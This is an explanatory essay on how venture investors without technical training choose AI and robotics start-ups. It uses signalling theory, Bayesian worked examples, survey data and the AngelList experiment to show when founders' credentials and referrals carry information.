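# How venture investors fund AI and robotics companies they cannot judge technically

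## Why investors often cannot judge the technology they fund

Venture capital is money that specialised firms invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. A venture capital firm (VC) raises most of this money from other people and makes its own money when the shares rise in value. These companies usually have little revenue and a short history, so the VC bases its decision to invest on a forecast. In frontier artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, the forecast depends on technical claims, for example that a new training method will keep producing gains as the models grow, or that a robot hand can grip objects that were not in its training data.

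Many venture investors are generalists, meaning they have no research or engineering training in the field of the company they are considering. Some pay experts for an opinion. Generalists also rely heavily on signals. A signal is something an investor can observe, such as a founder's former employer or the names of the other investors, that correlates with a quality the investor cannot observe.

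### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises its money in separate funds, each with a fixed life, usually ten years. Nearly all the money comes from outside investors called limited partners, typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. They leave the choice of companies to the general partners, who run the firm. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms and found that the average firm employed 14 people, about five of them senior partners. At roughly half the firms, every partner had to agree before the firm could invest, and only about 15% decided by majority vote. A partner who understands a technology therefore often has to persuade several colleagues who don't.

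A fund's ten-year life limits how long its companies have to succeed. Vault's careers guide *Venture Capital* describes a typical schedule in which a fund makes its first investments in years one to four, puts more money into the same companies in years three to seven, and sells its shares between years three and ten. A company that enters the portfolio in year four therefore has about six years to become something that a buyer or the stock market will pay for. The partners also have a personal interest in the timing, since they receive their share of the profit only when they return capital to the limited partners.

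Companies raise money in rounds. A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and larger rounds follow under the names Series A, Series B and so on. In each round a lead investor negotiates the price and terms and usually puts in the most money; the group of investors who take part in the same round is called a syndicate. Every new round creates new shares, which shrinks the percentage that earlier investors hold. If an investor puts in an amount K at a valuation V (counting the new money), and later rounds raise K₁ at V₁, K₂ at V₂ and so on, the investor's stake at the end is worth

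(K / V) × (1 − K₁ / V₁) × (1 − K₂ / V₂) × … × final value of the company.

Suppose a fund pays $2 million for 20% of a company in a seed round. Two later rounds each sell a fifth of the company to new investors, which cuts the fund's stake to 16% and then to 12.8%. If the company then sells for $1 billion, the fund receives $128 million. It could lose its entire $2 million investment in each of sixty other companies and still make a profit overall.

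That arithmetic explains much of how venture investors behave, because they can lose only what they put into a bad company but can miss a gain with no fixed limit by turning down a great one. Actual returns are about as lopsided as in the example. The firms surveyed by Gompers and colleagues reported that 9% of their past investments had returned more than ten times the money and 24% had lost money. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) cites earlier research on the full portfolio of one anonymous firm, where about 8% of the investments produced about 55% of the gross returns. Investors call these few companies outliers, and a fund without one has usually failed. An investor who refuses everything he cannot evaluate will avoid many losses but may well miss the company whose returns would have covered them.

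### Hidden information and shared uncertainty

Two different kinds of ignorance get in the way of judging a research company, and they call for different remedies.

A founder sometimes knows things that the investor does not, such as how many attempts came before the successful demonstration on film, which benchmark results she left out of the presentation, and whether the engineer who built the system is about to quit. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyses how this kind of gap affects a market, using the example of second-hand cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining Akerlof's share of that year's Nobel prize, called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to its literature.

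In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows a car's quality. At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. That average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of the price, so he declines. If he offers less, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average drops again. No car is sold at any price, although each one is worth more to the buyers than to its owner.

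The same problem affects start-ups. If investors cannot tell a robot that works reliably from one that worked once, they will offer both founders a price based on average quality. The founder with the better machine has the most reason to refuse and probably has alternatives, such as staying at her old laboratory or licensing the design, while the founder with the worse machine accepts gladly. Economists call this adverse selection. Venture markets do not collapse as Akerlof's car market does, partly because buyers and sellers find ways round the problem. Akerlof listed several, including guarantees, brand names and licences, and noted that a doctorate or "even the Nobel Prize" serves to some degree as a certificate of quality. A start-up with no money cannot offer much of a guarantee, but its founders can show their credentials.

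He also described an arrangement in India that looks a lot like a venture syndicate. People who wanted to start a factory or a plantation approached an established managing agency, because the agency's reputation gave other investors the confidence to invest.

Founder and investor share the other kind of ignorance. Nobody knows whether a training method that works on a small model will work on one a thousand times larger until somebody spends the money to find out. The founder may be honest and still be wrong. Akerlof contrasted this case with the first. If buyers and sellers have the same estimates of each car's quality, they trade. With an average quality of 1, owners will sell at a price of 1 and buyers will pay up to 1.5. Some buyers end up with a bad car, but the price already reflects that risk, and good cars are still sold.

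Signals help investors with hidden information. A former employer who promoted the founder three times, or a colleague who has seen the code, has had access to facts that the investor lacks, and their conduct reveals some of those facts. Signals help much less with shared uncertainty, when nobody yet knows whether the technology will work. A strong research record may improve the odds, because people who have been right before may choose better problems, but it cannot show whether an untested idea works. Investors manage that risk mainly by holding many companies at once and paying out money in stages.

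A generalist investor may learn nothing from a founder's papers, code and raw test results because he cannot understand them. The information is effectively hidden from him even though the founder has disclosed it. An honest inspection report would solve the problem for Akerlof's buyer, but more disclosure does not help this investor. He needs somebody to interpret the material, and he must then rely on signals again to decide whether to trust the interpreter.

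### Who the investors are

Jackson and Strebulaev assembled the largest dataset on American venture investors, mostly from archived copies of the firms' websites from 1996 to 2025. They identified 37,290 investment professionals, including junior analysts with no credited deals. Of these, 16,425 were credited with at least one investment, and 1,034 with six or more successful ones. An investment counted as successful if the company went public, sold for at least five times the capital it had raised, or reached a valuation of $1 billion.

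| Education before entering venture capital | All investment professionals | At least one investment | Six or more successful investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA | 31.5% | 38.0% | 49.6% |
| Advanced degree such as a PhD or MD | 10.4% | 14.6% | 19.4% |
| First degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | 35.7% | 39.5% | 52.3% |
| First degree in business or economics | 40.5% | 36.5% | 25.4% |

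About a quarter of the professionals had worked at a start-up, as had about a third of those with at least one investment. The share with start-up experience has stayed fairly stable over the years. The share with STEM degrees has fallen, while business degrees have become more common.

These figures probably overstate how many investors can assess an AI or robotics claim. The advanced degrees include medical doctorates, and the STEM category covers biology, chemistry and earth sciences as well as computer science. An engineering degree from 1995 is also limited preparation for judging a new method. However, 34.4% of those with at least one investment had worked at an established technology company, and some of them will have gained technical knowledge there that their degrees don't reflect.

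The right-hand column does not prove that technical training makes better investors, because almost half of the people in it have spent twenty years or more in the industry, and many of them therefore entered when STEM degrees were more common. When Jackson and Strebulaev used regressions to compare investors who had started in the same year, allowing for their other characteristics, those with a STEM degree had no more successes than those who had studied the humanities or arts, and if anything slightly fewer. Business graduates did worse than both. Investors with an advanced degree had 19% more successes over their careers, but the advantage was mainly in companies that went public and was absent for billion-dollar valuations. Doctors and biologists who back drug companies could account for that pattern. For individual deals, neither the subject of the first degree nor an advanced degree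 made a significant difference.

So a lack of technical training does not obviously cost a venture investor money. But the data cover every industry, and 43.6% of the companies sell software, much of which an intelligent outsider can try himself. Jackson and Strebulaev did not test whether an investor with a doctorate in robotics is better at picking robotics companies, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

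Jackson and Strebulaev found that a small share of investors make most of the money. Only 38% of investors with at least one investment ever had a success. Where the records allowed an estimate of profits, the total came to about $1.2 trillion in 2024 dollars. The top 1% of investors, about 120 people, accounted for 56.6% of it, and the top 5% accounted for 90%. Chance alone would produce some of this concentration, since a single outlier can make a career, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it, because past success predicts later success. An investor with five or more earlier successes was 6.7 percentage points more likely to succeed on the next deal, against an average success rate of 14.2%. Jackson and Strebulaev could not tell whether such investors choose better companies or help them more afterwards. Some of the advantage comes from access to deals, since investors who narrowly made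 *Forbes* magazine's Midas List of top investors went on to back more companies that reached very high valuations.

### How firms choose among companies

The survey by Gompers and colleagues is still the most detailed account of how venture investors select companies. Investors answered it between November 2015 and March 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT, when a typical technology investment was a software or internet company. It is therefore best read as a description of the habits that venture firms brought into the AI boom. The sample leans towards graduates of leading business schools, and the median respondent placed their own previous fund in the top quarter of the industry.

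Venture investors mostly fund companies that they meet through people they know or seek out themselves. They traced 31% of the deals they had closed in the past year to their professional networks, 20% to referrals from other investors and 8% to referrals from companies they had already funded. They had sought out another 28% themselves. Only 10% began with an approach from the company's own management, and 2% came from searching data by computer.

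For every investment it made, the average firm considered about 100 companies. It met the managers of 28, discussed 10 among its partners, and began due diligence (the formal checks before investing) on about five. The table compares firms that specialise in information technology with those that specialise in healthcare.

| Survey by Gompers and colleagues | All firms | Information technology | Healthcare |
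|---|---|---|---|
| Companies considered per investment | 101 | 151 | 78 |
| Companies whose managers the firm met | 28 | 50 | 20 |
| Companies that reached due diligence | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Hours of due diligence per deal | 118 | 76 | 120 |
| Days to close a deal | 83 | 59 | 98 |
| Firms that rank the team first | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Firms that rank the product first | 13% | 12% | 34% |

By the investors' own estimate, the average deal got 118 hours of checking, or about three working weeks for one person. Those hours covered the market, the finances and calls to ten references as well as the product. Investors who specialize in technology spent 76 hours per deal. Investors had already rejected about 95 of every 100 companies before any formal checking began, based on a summary, a meeting or a discussion among partners. If they wrongly reject a founder at that stage because of a weak signal,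 no later technical review will correct the mistake.

Asked what drove their choices, 95% of firms named the management team as important, 83% the business model, 74% the product (which includes technology) and 68% the market. The team's lead widened when firms had to pick a single factor, with 47% choosing the team, 13% the product and 10% the business model. Asked to explain their successful investments, 56% gave the team as the main reason and 9% gave technology.

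Healthcare investors, by contrast, ranked the product and the team equally. Their firms also had more than twice as many venture partners as the technology investors' firms. These part-time advisers may be medical school faculty. Gompers and colleagues suggest that patents and other assets matter more in healthcare than the particular people do. Another possible explanation is that these investors had someone at hand who could evaluate the product. The survey results fit both explanations, but they show that how heavily venture investors rely on the team varies by industry.

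Many firms did not specialise in that way, and about 39% had no industry focus. Of all firms, 44% said they often made investment decisions by gut feeling. The share was 48% among firms that invest only in the earliest stages, where there is least to measure.

Competition further shortens the time investors have to check a company. Firms issued 1.7 term sheets (documents proposing a price and conditions) for each deal they closed, partly because other investors were bidding for the same companies. Gompers and colleagues note that, to secure a company rivals also want, a firm will occasionally send its term sheet before formal due diligence has started.

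## When a signal can replace a judgement

Generalist investors rely on signals such as a founder's former employer or the person who introduced her. These signals help if they are more common among good companies than bad ones, but investors profit from them only if the shares are not already priced high enough to cancel the advantage.

### Spence's condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained when a credential carries information, using the example of an employer who cannot observe a worker's ability before hiring him. He concluded that a credential separates able people from less able ones only if able people can get it with less time, effort or money. If everyone must spend the same to get it, either everyone finds it worth having or nobody does, and the employer learns nothing from it.

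His example has two groups of workers. Each worker in the first group produces 1 for the employer, and each worker in the second produces 2. An amount of education y costs the first group y but the second only y/2, and it makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least a required amount y* belong to the second group, so he pays them 2 and everyone else 1. A worker in the first group who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is more than 1, so he does without it. A worker in the second group ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is less than 2. So at any requirement between 1 and 2, only the second group gets educated, and the employer finds that his belief was right. Both groups would get the education if he required 0.8, and neither would if he required 2.5.

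The education in this example works as a signal even though it teaches the workers nothing useful. Similarly, an investor can use admission to a famous laboratory as a signal if he believes that people who would make good founders find it easier to get in, even if he doesn't think the laboratory makes them better founders. That belief could be wrong because, as Spence pointed out, one kind of ability can make a credential easier to get while another makes no difference. A research record may show how good someone is at research without showing much about whether she can hire a sales team.

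Credentials can also persist after they stop being informative. If employers assume that anyone without a degree lacks ability, everyone may rationally get one, and employers can then no longer use it to tell candidates apart. A founder's slide deck is probably similar, because she would struggle to get a meeting without one, but weak founders have them too.

### Four credentials

A research post at a leading AI laboratory meets Spence's condition fairly well. The laboratory's technical staff interviewed the founder and then watched her work, and the laboratory itself suffers if it hires badly. The economist Joseph Stiglitz called arrangements that sort people by quality "screening devices" and compared them to egg sorters. An investor who relies on the founder's former post is using the result of a screen run by somebody better qualified. But the laboratory was looking for researchers, and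 an investor can't tell from the job title alone what she did there or whether her managers wanted her to stay.

A published paper is a weaker signal than it looks. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted about a quarter of the papers submitted to its main track in 2025 (5,290 of 21,575), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A rejected team can try again elsewhere. If acceptance were pure luck, with a one-in-four chance each time, a team that sent a poor paper to four conferences in turn would get it published 68% of the time. Reviewing is better than a lottery, but luck plays a large part. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 NeurIPS experiment which found that whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on which reviewers it got.

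Papers have also become easier to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who began drafting with language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. They also found that language models had reversed the old link between complex writing and good research. Submissions to ICML, another leading AI conference, roughly doubled from 12,107 in 2025 to 24,371 in 2026, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). An investor who cannot judge a paper should therefore give less weight to its existence than five years ago.

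A major scientific prize easily meets the condition because it is very hard to win without outstanding work, but hardly anyone has one. Spence considered a case in which people can acquire only one or three units of education. Less able workers would also find one unit worth acquiring, and three would not be worth it even for able workers, so neither amount separates the groups. Investors may face a similar gap between papers and prizes, since many good researchers have plenty of papers but no prize.

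How well a demonstration distinguishes a good robot from a weak one depends on how it is staged. Suppose one robot completes a task 95% of the time and another completes it half the time. To film a single success, the first team needs about one take on average and the second needs two, so the film barely helps an investor tell them apart. If the investor instead asks to see ten successes in a row, in person, and the attempts are independent, the better robot manages this about 60% of the time and the other about once in a thousand.

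### What happens when a signal becomes cheap

Language models let economists observe what happens when a signal that was hard to produce becomes easy. For *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in 2023 with job candidates and entrepreneurs. Each entrepreneur wrote a pitch in an industry she knew and another in an industry she didn't, first unaided and then with the option of using ChatGPT. People with investing experience then rated the pitches and estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in the industry.

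With ChatGPT available, the pitches got slightly better ratings and became more alike. In the hiring and investing experiments combined, evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. Their average estimate of the chance that a writer was experienced stayed at 45%, but they found it harder to tell which writers were. They also offered about 6% to 9% more for costlier evidence, such as independent market research. The loss of accuracy is modest, and one measure of it was not statistically significant, perhaps because even unaided pitches were a weak guide to expertise.

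Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, the effect went the other way. ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than beginners', and evaluators found it easier to tell the two groups apart. This is what we would expect from Spence's condition, because a tool that helps able people more widens the gap between how hard the signal is for them to produce and how hard it is for others.

Evidence from hiring suggests that evaluators rely more on reputation when writing becomes a less useful signal. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs, after it introduced a tool that writes cover letters. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and the worker's reputation score rose by 22%. They suggest that this shift may favour established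 workers over newcomers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Neither paper is about venture capital, and Cui and her co-authors found no change in overall hiring or wages. But investors receive many written pitches. If those pitches now carry less information, sensible investors will rely more on a founder's employment history and on people they trust, which helps founders who already have a strong history and know those people.

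### From a signal to a probability

An investor can use Spence's condition to decide whether a signal carries any information. To work out how far it should move his estimate, he needs Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × (share of outliers with the signal ÷ share of other companies with the signal)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the signal is equally common in both groups and should change nothing.

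The figures in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that 2% of companies become outliers. This is the base rate, the share that succeed before the investor knows anything about a particular company. Suppose also that 60% of outliers, but only 15% of other companies, have a founder with a strong pedigree, meaning an impressive record of employers, universities, publications, prizes or earlier companies. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15, or 4. The odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 4 to 49, which is a probability of 4 in 53, or about 7.5%. The same calculation for 10,000 companies looks like this:

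| | Outliers | Other companies | Total | Chance of an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pedigree | 120 | 1,470 | 1,590 | 7.5% |
| No strong pedigree | 80 | 8,330 | 8,410 | 0.95% |
| All companies | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% |

A pedigree is four times as common among outliers as among other companies, but only 7.5% of companies with a pedigree become outliers. People often confuse that figure with the share of outliers that have a pedigree, which is 60%. Profiles of successful founders encourage the mistake because they describe only outliers.

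The base rate in the example is realistic for American start-ups in general. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of outliers at 1.9% among companies just starting out. It counts a company as an outlier if it sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. The fundraising criterion is a poor fit for frontier AI, because a company that raises that much for research counts as a success before it has a product.

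Chen and colleagues also give a rate of 3.2% for companies backed by Y Combinator, a programme for new start-ups, and 5.6% for those backed by top-tier venture firms. The odds for companies backed by the top firms are about three times the average. That factor reflects everything the firms do, including the help they give companies after investing and their ability to attract good founders. A ratio of 4 for pedigree alone is therefore generous, although a single credential can come close. Figures in *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) imply a ratio of about 3 for founders who have previously sold a company or taken one public.

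The base rate also varies with the kind of company. In a different set of start-ups, *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) reports a success rate of 4.09% overall and 17.17% for chip companies, using a looser definition of success that includes raising late-stage funding. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the overall figure to about 15% and the chip figure to about 45%. An investor who learned in one industry how often founders with a good pedigree succeed can therefore badly misjudge their chances in another.

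A technical opinion enters the calculation in the same way. If an expert approves of the technology at 80% of future outliers and 40% of other companies, her approval has a ratio of 2. A generalist who would be equally impressed by both groups has a ratio of 1. His own reading of the code should not change his estimate, so he is better off relying on pedigree. Pedigree is still a poor reason to skip the expert's opinion, because if the two are independent, the investor can multiply their ratios and reach about 14%.

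Some investors have better direct information about a company than others, and Kurlat and Scheuer (2017), in *Signaling to Experts*, extended Spence's model to cover such differences among buyers. An investor who can evaluate a prototype relies less on the founder's credentials, and may back people whom generalists would pass over.

### Signals that repeat each other

When someone the investor knows introduces a founder with a strong pedigree, the referral is useful only if it adds to what the investor already knows. If people who have worked closely with the founders refer 30% of the 120 outliers with a strong pedigree and 10% of the 1,470 other companies with one, 36 of the 183 referred companies would be outliers. A referral would then raise the chance of success from 7.5% to about 20%.

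Suppose instead that people make introductions largely because the founder used to work somewhere famous. They refer 60% of the outliers and 50% of the rest, or 72 outliers and 735 others. The ratio is only 1.2, and the chance rises to about 9%, because the introduction mostly repeats what the investor already knew from the founder's work history.

An investor can't easily tell whether a referral adds anything to a founder's CV, since the introductory email may be equally warm either way. It helps to ask what the referrer knows that isn't on the CV. A former manager who watched the founder rescue a failing training run has new information, while an acquaintance who is impressed by her old employer has none.

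The error grows with each additional signal. Suppose a former colleague makes the introduction and another investor then joins because of the same famous employer. If the generalist treats both as independent evidence with a ratio of 3, he multiplies 4 by 3 by 3 and gets a probability of 42%. If each ratio is really 1.2, the correct figure is about 11%. This mistake is easy to make in a small field such as frontier AI research, where many of the people giving references come from the same few laboratories.

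### Two ways to be wrong

An investor who backs only founders with a strong pedigree will make two kinds of error. He will back some companies that fail (false positives) and turn down some that become outliers (false negatives). In the example, he meets 1,470 companies that have the signal but don't become outliers, and he turns away 80 of the 200 outliers, or 40%.

His rule can still be sensible, even though it misses two fifths of the companies he is looking for. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the companies without a strong pedigree become outliers, and he has no other way to find the 80 among the 8,410. If he picked from that group at random, he would do half as well as if he picked from all companies at random.

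Researchers who build software to select start-ups generally treat false positives as worse than false negatives. Chen and colleagues, for example, score their models more on whether the selected founders succeed than on whether the models find every successful founder. This seems to contradict the economics of venture capital, in which missing an outlier success costs far more than making a failed investment.

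The contradiction mostly disappears when we consider how few companies a fund can back. A firm that can back 20 companies out of 2,000 will miss most of the outliers whatever it does, and each bad choice takes a place from another company. Its return depends on how good its 20 choices are. *From Ideas to Actions* gives a different justification, that a rejection can mean a request for more evidence instead of a final no. That works for software that advises an investor, but it is little help to a founder who never gets a reply.

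Under stricter rules, a larger share of the founders selected generally succeed, but more of the successful founders are missed. Chen and colleagues tested language models on a sample in which 9% of founders succeeded. Of the founders one model selected, 59% succeeded, but it found only 3% of all the successful founders in the sample. Another model found 69% of the successful founders, but only 13% of those it selected succeeded.

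An investor would also have trouble learning from experience whether his rule works. *Policy Induction* (2025) tested a single selection policy on four groups of founders, each with 40 successes and 2,000 failures, which is roughly the number of companies a venture firm reviews in a year. On average, about 17% of the founders the policy picked succeeded, nearly nine times the rate expected by chance, and it found 16% of the successes. But the share of picks that succeeded ranged from 7% to 31% across the four groups, so a firm using this policy could have had a very good year or a mediocre one without changing anything.

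The employers in Spence's model learn soon after hiring whether they were right, and they adjust their beliefs. Venture investors typically wait eight to twelve years for a company to go public or be sold. They also learn nothing about the founders they turned down unless another firm funds those founders. Spence noted that when employers' beliefs drive a group out of a market, employers get no evidence that could change those beliefs. Similarly, if no investor funds roboticists from little-known universities, the belief that such roboticists rarely build large companies will appear correct.

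### The price of a good signal

All these probabilities leave out what the investor pays. Suppose that an outlier ends up worth $1 billion, that later rounds shrink an early investor's stake to 64% of its original size, and that every other company returns nothing. An investor who buys at a valuation of $12.8 million gets back 50 times his money if the company is an outlier, so he breaks even with a 2% chance of success. If competition pushes the valuation up to $64 million, he gets back only 10 times his money and needs a 10% chance to break even.

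| What the investor knows | Chance of an outlier | Average value of $1 invested at 50 times | Average value of $1 invested at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong pedigree | 0.95% | $0.48 | $0.10 |
| Strong pedigree | 7.5% | $3.77 | $0.75 |
| Strong pedigree, and a referral because of it | 8.9% | $4.46 | $0.89 |
| Strong pedigree, and an independent referral | 19.7% | $9.84 | $1.97 |

At the lower price, a founder with a strong pedigree is an excellent bet. At the higher price, the investor loses a quarter of his money on average, even though he is right that she is much more likely to succeed than other founders. The type of referral also matters more at this price. An investor who mistakes a referral based on pedigree for an independent one expects to double his money, but the investment returns an average of 89 cents per dollar.

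On the same assumptions, a company with a strong pedigree is worth at most about $48 million and one without is worth about $6 million, so an investor would do better to buy into the second at $5 million than the first at $64 million. When many investors can see the same signal and bid against each other, much of the signal's value goes to the founder, who sells her shares at a higher price.

In frontier AI, a founder who raises a great deal may be more likely to succeed as a result, because money buys computing power and helps to recruit researchers. The chance of success may therefore rise with the price, which is a reasonable objection to this argument. But the effect would have to be large. In the example, the chance would have to rise from 7.5% to 10% just for the investor to break even after the fivefold increase in price.

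Some evidence fits the view that prices reflect what investors know. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) compares investors' returns with those of portfolios picked at random. Some random portfolios will do very well by luck, so a fair test compares the best investor with the best of an equal number of random portfolios. On that test, even the top-ranked investors did no better than chance. This is compatible with Jackson and Strebulaev's finding that investors with several past successes are more likely to succeed again. Jackson and Strebulaev counted successful companies, and an investor can pick more of those than his rivals and still earn no more if he pays full price for them.

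## Why investors give the founding team so much weight

A survey by Gompers and colleagues found that venture investors give the founding team more weight than the product or the business model. Investors may do this because they cannot judge the idea and treat a good team as evidence that the idea is good. Or they may be investing mainly in the team itself, since capable people can carry out a plan and replace it if it fails.

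The two explanations lead to different advice. If the team matters only as a sign of how good the idea is, an investor who pays an expert to assess the idea should afterwards care much less about who the founders are. If the team is valuable in itself, a technical report is no substitute for assessing the team, and the investor may lose most of what he paid for if the founders leave.

A team can be evidence about an idea because good founders give up other opportunities to pursue it. Suppose a researcher gives up $10 million in pay by leaving a laboratory and will own 40% of her new company. Leaving makes financial sense only if she expects the company to be worth at least $25 million on average. A founder who gives up $200,000 for the same stake needs to expect only $500,000. An investor who knows nothing about the technology can therefore infer more confidence from the first departure than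 from the second. The inference weakens if the new company pays the researcher a large salary out of the investors' money, or if her old laboratory would take her back.

### The AngelList experiment

Researchers cannot easily use ordinary investment records to separate the team's influence on investors from the idea's, because good founders tend to have good ideas and the records rarely include companies that investors turned down. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment on AngelList, a website where start-ups look for investors. Laws worked for AngelList.

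AngelList regularly emailed its investors about promising start-ups. Each email described the company's product and market and gave the amount it wanted to raise. It could also include a line each on the founders' background, traction (early evidence of demand, such as revenue or user growth) and existing investors. AngelList included a line only when the facts were impressive enough, so investors who saw nothing about the team would assume that the founders' record was unremarkable.

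Over eight weeks in the summer of 2013, Bernstein and his co-authors sent 16,981 emails about 21 real start-ups to 4,494 investors. They randomly hid some of the lines AngelList would normally show. If a company had both an impressive team and traction, for example, some recipients saw both lines, some saw only the team and some saw only the traction. No investor received two emails about the same company.

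Recipients opened about half of the emails. They clicked through to the company's full profile in 16.5% of the emails they opened, which the experimenters took as a sign of interest. The table shows how many percentage points that click rate changed when an email included each line.

| Investors | Team | Current investors | Traction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.2 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| At least one past investment | +1.7 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
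| No past investments | +5.4 | +6.9 | +7.2 |

For investors as a whole, the line about the team raised the click rate by 2.2 points, about 13% of its usual level. The effects of the other two lines were smaller and could have been due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that information about the founders matters most to investors at this stage. The experiment is good evidence that investors respond to the team, but much weaker evidence that they respond to it more than to traction, because the estimates are imprecise. Allowing for the usual sampling error, the true effect of the team line is between about 0.2 and 4.2 points, and that of the traction line is between about −1.1 and 4.3.

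Random assignment made a large difference to the results. When the experimenters analysed only the emails that AngelList would have sent anyway, with nothing hidden, the team line appeared to add 4.6 points and the traction line 3.7. Those figures are probably too high because impressive teams also had more attractive companies. The same problem may affect venture investors' beliefs, because their past successes had strong ideas as well as strong founders, and they have no experiment to separate the two.

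Beginners, the roughly 18% of the sample who had never made an investment, responded to all three lines. Investors who had made at least one investment responded only to the team, and even that effect was on the edge of statistical significance. Bernstein and colleagues think that experienced investors may have learned that early traction and the names of other investors predict little. Beginners may also doubt their own ability to judge a team and rely on other people's opinions. The difference largely disappeared when the experimenters compared the less experienced half of investors with the more experienced half, so it mostly concerns complete beginners. Beginners also responded to the team at least as strongly as everyone else, so experience does not seem to explain why investors care about founders.

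### Investors who knew the sector

The experiment also tested why the team matters. If investors use the team only to guess whether the idea is good, those who know the sector should rely less on the team, because they can judge the idea from the email's description.

Investors and start-ups on AngelList both chose labels for their markets, such as mobile software or clean technology. Bernstein and colleagues measured how closely each investor's labels matched those of each start-up and counted the closest quarter as specialists. Specialists were 3.9 points more likely to click, but the team line affected them almost exactly as much as it affected other investors, with an estimated difference of 0.2 points.

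Shai Bernstein concluded in an interview with Stanford's business school that investors care about a team's ability to carry out the idea (Zimmerman 2015, *Shai Bernstein*). He said specialists may be able to judge an idea, but "they aren't the ones that will execute it".

This suggests that the team is more than a signal of the idea, but the evidence is not conclusive. An investor can choose the label "clean technology" out of interest in that market without being able to assess a new battery. Even an expert could learn little about a technology from one paragraph in an email. Both groups may therefore have relied on the team because neither could judge the idea.

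The test may also have been too imprecise to detect a difference. When Bernstein and colleagues compared one quarter of investors with the rest in other parts of the analysis, the standard error of the difference in responses to the team line was about 2 points. If the comparison of specialists with other investors was similarly precise, it could not rule out a difference of 4 points in either direction. The whole effect of the team line was only 2.2 points, so the result is compatible with specialists caring about the team as much as everyone else or barely at all.

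The healthcare investors surveyed by Gompers and colleagues relied less on the team and may have had experts to consult, which is some evidence to the contrary.

### From clicks to large investments

About 15% of clicks led to a request to meet the founders within three days, but only about 3% led to an investment that AngelList knew of. The true investment rate may be closer to 6%, because AngelList estimated that half of completed rounds went unreported. If the extra people who clicked because of the team line invested at the same rate as the others who clicked, the line would produce roughly one extra investment for every 750 to 1,500 opened emails.

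Investors who clicked through from the email could see the company's full profile, including whatever the email had hidden, so the experiment cannot measure how much the team affected their final decision. Bernstein described it as a study of the initial filter, in which an investor might reduce 1,000 business plans to 50 meetings and then to two investments. That filter still matters here because venture firms reject most companies before they check anything technical.

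The companies were very different from a frontier AI laboratory. The typical start-up wanted to raise about $1.3 million at a valuation of about $5 million, and 18 of the 21 worked in information technology, many of them selling to consumers. The recipients were mostly angel investors, who invest their own money in young companies, and 60% of them had founded a company. An investor about to put $100 million of other people's money into a company will make more enquiries than one reading an email.

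Investors also had very little information about the teams. Most of the lines named only former employers and universities. One team had worked at Microsoft and Google, another had studied at Stanford and Berkeley, and a third had experience at Starbucks and Nabisco. Investors responded to these names without learning what the founders had done there, so they were inferring whatever they valued in a team from where its members had worked or studied.

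### What counts as pedigree in frontier AI

Investors in frontier AI also look at where a team has worked, but the most valuable credential is often a particular model or research project. When Embo, which is developing AI to control robots, announced its seed round, it named three of its team's earlier projects (Dreamer, VideoGPT and Diffusion Forcing) before former employers such as Google DeepMind and Nvidia (Embo, 2026). An investor can learn more from a project than from an employer's name because papers list their authors and other researchers can say whether the work was important.

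Academic research can also serve as a credential for founders. Eric Nguyen worked on AI and DNA as a doctoral student at Stanford before he founded Radical Numerics, which develops AI models for biology and has raised a $50 million seed round (Fortune, 2026). Phylo, a company building software for scientists, grew out of Biomni, an open-source research assistant for biomedicine. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz explained on its website why it invested in Phylo, describing the founders' graduate research and how quickly other researchers had adopted Biomni. Open-source software is an unusually informative credential because outsiders can test whether it works, although widespread use doesn't show that anybody will pay for it.

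Investors also give weight to senior posts. Kevin Weil, the former head of OpenAI's science division, raised $215 million for Warp Sciences (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). The company is building an automated laboratory for the chemistry involved in making drugs. Unlike a paper, a senior post suggests that somebody has managed people and budgets, but a manager may have been further from the technical work.

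Investors also look for founders who can attract other good researchers. Jeff Dean and three colleagues started Discovery Loop, an AI company, in August 2026. It received thousands of job applications within a day of its launch and had 43 people by early December, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026).

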